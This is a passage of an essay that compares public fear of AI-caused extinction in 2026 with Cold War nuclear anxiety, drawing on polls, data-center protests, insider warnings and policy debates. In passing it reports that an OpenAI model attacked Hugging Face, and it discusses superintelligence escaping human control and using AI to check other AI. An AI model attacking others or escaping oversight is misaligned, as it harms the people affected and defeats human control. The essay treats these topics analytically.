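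Using chatbots for everyday tasks such as email while fearing that AI could cause human extinction resembles the double life that Lifton described, but it is weak evidence of numbing or denial. One person who gives up chatbots does not noticeably lower the risk of extinction and still has to do those tasks.

Support for restrictions is broad, as it was for the nuclear freeze. Quinnipiac University found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped. However, agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and these surveys did not measure how many people had written to Congress or joined a group.

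People also have little reason to think anyone will listen. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that the best-known warning of that September did not include anything people should do. More than forty years earlier, an audience member had interrupted an antinuclear speech to ask what people should do.

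By contrast, local opposition to data centers blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count cited in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At least 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their own area. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

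Like opponents of fallout, opponents of data centers can point to a harm that reaches their own homes and appeal to officials who can stop it. But the harm from data centers is mostly financial. In one survey, 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. The protests are good evidence that people will act against the AI industry, but they do not show that fear of extinction moves them to do so.

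In a discussion published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI more salient to voters. The Cuban missile crisis made people think about nuclear war, but few of the Illinois residents interviewed at the time did anything about it.

### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives." He had worked there for four months, after a period at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

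Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. About as many people watched *The Day After* for two hours on ABC, but the numbers are not really comparable, because X counts a view when the post appears on a screen, even for a moment, and can count the same person several times.

*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning of extinction from AI. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security specialists thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had championed the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening."

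Other insiders had said much the same thing with far less effect. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. The public was already angry about data centers by September, and the post may have started an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims.

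Boyer similarly explained the rise and fall of nuclear concern by what else was happening rather than by the strength of the argument. Washington was already nervous about AI because an OpenAI model had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. It is too early to say whether this attention will last. The salience of nuclear war faded several weeks after *The Day After*, and the September polls all came within about three weeks of Coxon's post.

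### Fear as marketing

Anthropic was also weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and some critics called the warnings advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders say their products could end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio makes a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

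Editors at the technology site TechCrunch debated the charge, and 凤凰网 summarized the debate in Chinese in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec suggested that a company can show off its model by describing how dangerous it is, even if the speakers are sincerely worried, because investors may take danger as a sign of technical leadership. Anthony Ha replied that Coxon was different from executives who talk about risk, since he had given up his job. Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents looked more like companies losing track of their own models than like publicity.

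In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing.

Critics made a similar charge against the psychiatrists who studied children's fear of nuclear war, accusing them of serving a political cause rather than a company's share price. Neither motive refutes a claim, but the psychiatrists' claims were easier to check. They said that many children were afraid, and larger surveys partly confirmed this. Nobody can check Hubinger's 10 percent estimate this way. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who himself puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling." But Hubinger studies the systems he is warning about, whereas the psychiatrists had no special knowledge of how likely a nuclear war was.

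The marketing explanation also has to account for insiders' requests to pace or slow AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slowdown. The executives might want a slowdown because it would protect the companies already in front, but that motive does not easily explain why Coxon resigned.

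### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Jacobin also complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

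The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, ratings of how much the harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

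The experiments randomly assigned what participants read, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than most studies of *The Day After*. But participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments cannot show what months of coverage would do.

They also don't cover governments, funders and campaign groups, which have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still distract these organizations from immediate concerns. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. During the Cold War, the campaign group SANE did shift its priorities in this way, putting Vietnam ahead of disarmament, although its members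 presumably still cared about the bomb.

In the third experiment, participants thought catastrophic outcomes were less likely than present harms but rated their impact about the same. The similar impact ratings are odd, because human extinction would be much worse than biased software. Perhaps the ten-point scale was too narrow to show the difference, or perhaps participants had no clear picture of the catastrophe, as many Americans had no clear picture of nuclear war.

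### Presidents and senators

In 2023, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, a film whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about." That October, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

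The film seems at most to have reinforced a concern that Biden already had, since the White House had negotiated voluntary safety commitments with AI companies that July. The evidence of its effect is also weaker than for *The Day After*, which Reagan had watched at the same retreat forty years earlier. Reagan recorded his own reaction in his diary, while the story about Biden comes from an aide who was explaining a new policy to reporters.

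Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest in Congress to restrict AI. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which has not become law. He had also proposed a moratorium on data centers, and he arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* lists several other alarmed members, including Senator Chris Murphy, who accused AI companies of racing to build "a death machine." President Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction and opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. Reagan similarly objected that the nuclear freeze would favor the Soviet Union.

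Trump's public statements do not show whether he is privately afraid of AI. Historians waited decades for the diaries and minutes that showed what earlier leaders felt.

### Doctors, storytellers and the people in the labs

Some physicians who campaigned against nuclear weapons have also warned about AI. In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (2023), Frederik Federspiel and colleagues, several from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, called for a moratorium on self-improving general AI until governments regulate it. Doctors have not built a mass movement against AI like the one they built against nuclear weapons. They also have less relevant expertise, since medical training might help predict the course of an engineered epidemic but not whether an AI system will escape control.

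The best-known book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Like Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), it asks readers to face extinction directly. The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) follows a filmmaker and expectant father who wonders what kind of world his child will live in. Teenagers in the 1980s had a similar worry and asked whether to have children at all. No film about AI has yet had an audience as large as that of *The Day After*, and researchers do not seem to have questioned people before and after they watched a film or read a book about AI risk.

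Bachman's team tracked young people's fear of nuclear war by including the same question in a broader survey every year. Nobody seems to have studied children's fear of AI as carefully, and research on young adults is only a partial substitute. Gallup found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' views worsened the most, but its questions covered business and jobs as well as AI's overall effect. In Britain, a King's College London survey found that 41 percent of people aged 16 and over were afraid of AI, but it did not separate fear of extinction from other fears.

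Systematic studies of distress among AI safety researchers are also hard to find. Public resignations and open letters come from people who chose to speak, so they may not be representative. Someone can also believe in a 10 percent risk of extinction without being unwell. Axios sketches a typical Anthropic employee who spends all day watching AI improve, then discusses with like-minded friends whether it will cure cancer or destroy humanity.

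If this sketch is accurate, working closely with AI seems to leave some people at Anthropic more alarmed. The opposite happened at the Livermore weapons laboratory, where Gusterson found that nuclear tests taught designers to trust their control over the bomb. Both he and Cohn also grew less afraid as they spent time with nuclear experts. The bomb designers saw their devices explode as predicted, whereas AI researchers keep seeing models behave unexpectedly. But Axios was describing an imagined employee, not reporting survey results, and worried people may have been more likely to join Anthropic in the first place.

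### Is faith in AI a new nuclearism?

Lifton thought people had come to look to nuclear weapons for protection from nuclear weapons. AI companies arguably do something similar when they warn that superintelligence may escape human control and then propose to control it with more AI. In 2023, for example, OpenAI announced that it would try to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to help align systems smarter than people.

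Lifton had little evidence that the bomb's keenest supporters had once been among the most frightened. The comparison fits AI better in this respect, because several leaders of AI companies have publicly given alarming estimates of its risks. Elon Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly." But relying on nuclear weapons was supposed to relieve the fear, whereas these leaders still say they are worried.

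The usual reply is that AI, unlike bombs, has real benefits. People already use AI to write, program and look up medical questions, whereas Edward Teller, seeking a peaceful use for hydrogen bombs, proposed blasting out a harbor in Alaska for which there was little need. People can want AI's benefits without feeling awe or fearing death. Companies may also believe that if they stopped, less careful rivals would build the same systems. That is a judgment about competitors, much as support for deterrence could be a judgment about the Soviet Union.

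This answers the charge that all enthusiasm for AI is a kind of worship, but it does not show that AI can keep stronger AI under control. A system could help cure cancer and still be impossible to supervise. Researchers can test the narrower claim about control, for example by planting faults in one model and checking whether another finds them. A company that changed its plans when such tests failed would not be acting on faith. It would be closer to what Lifton described if it answered every question about control by talking about cures.

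### No drills or shelters

Civil defense has no real counterpart in the response to AI. No government has run a national drill for an AI takeover, handed out millions of booklets on AI risk, or taught children what to do if a system escapes. Planners in the 1950s could imagine bombs on particular cities and estimate the casualties, but there is no agreed AI catastrophe to rehearse, and nobody knows how a family should prepare for one.

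Unlike the civil defense agency in the 1950s, American officials have also not tried to keep public fear at a useful level. Trump and the Pentagon have mostly played down the danger. The best-known emergency proposal in Congress, Representative Ted Lieu's "kill switch" for AI, would not require the public to prepare.
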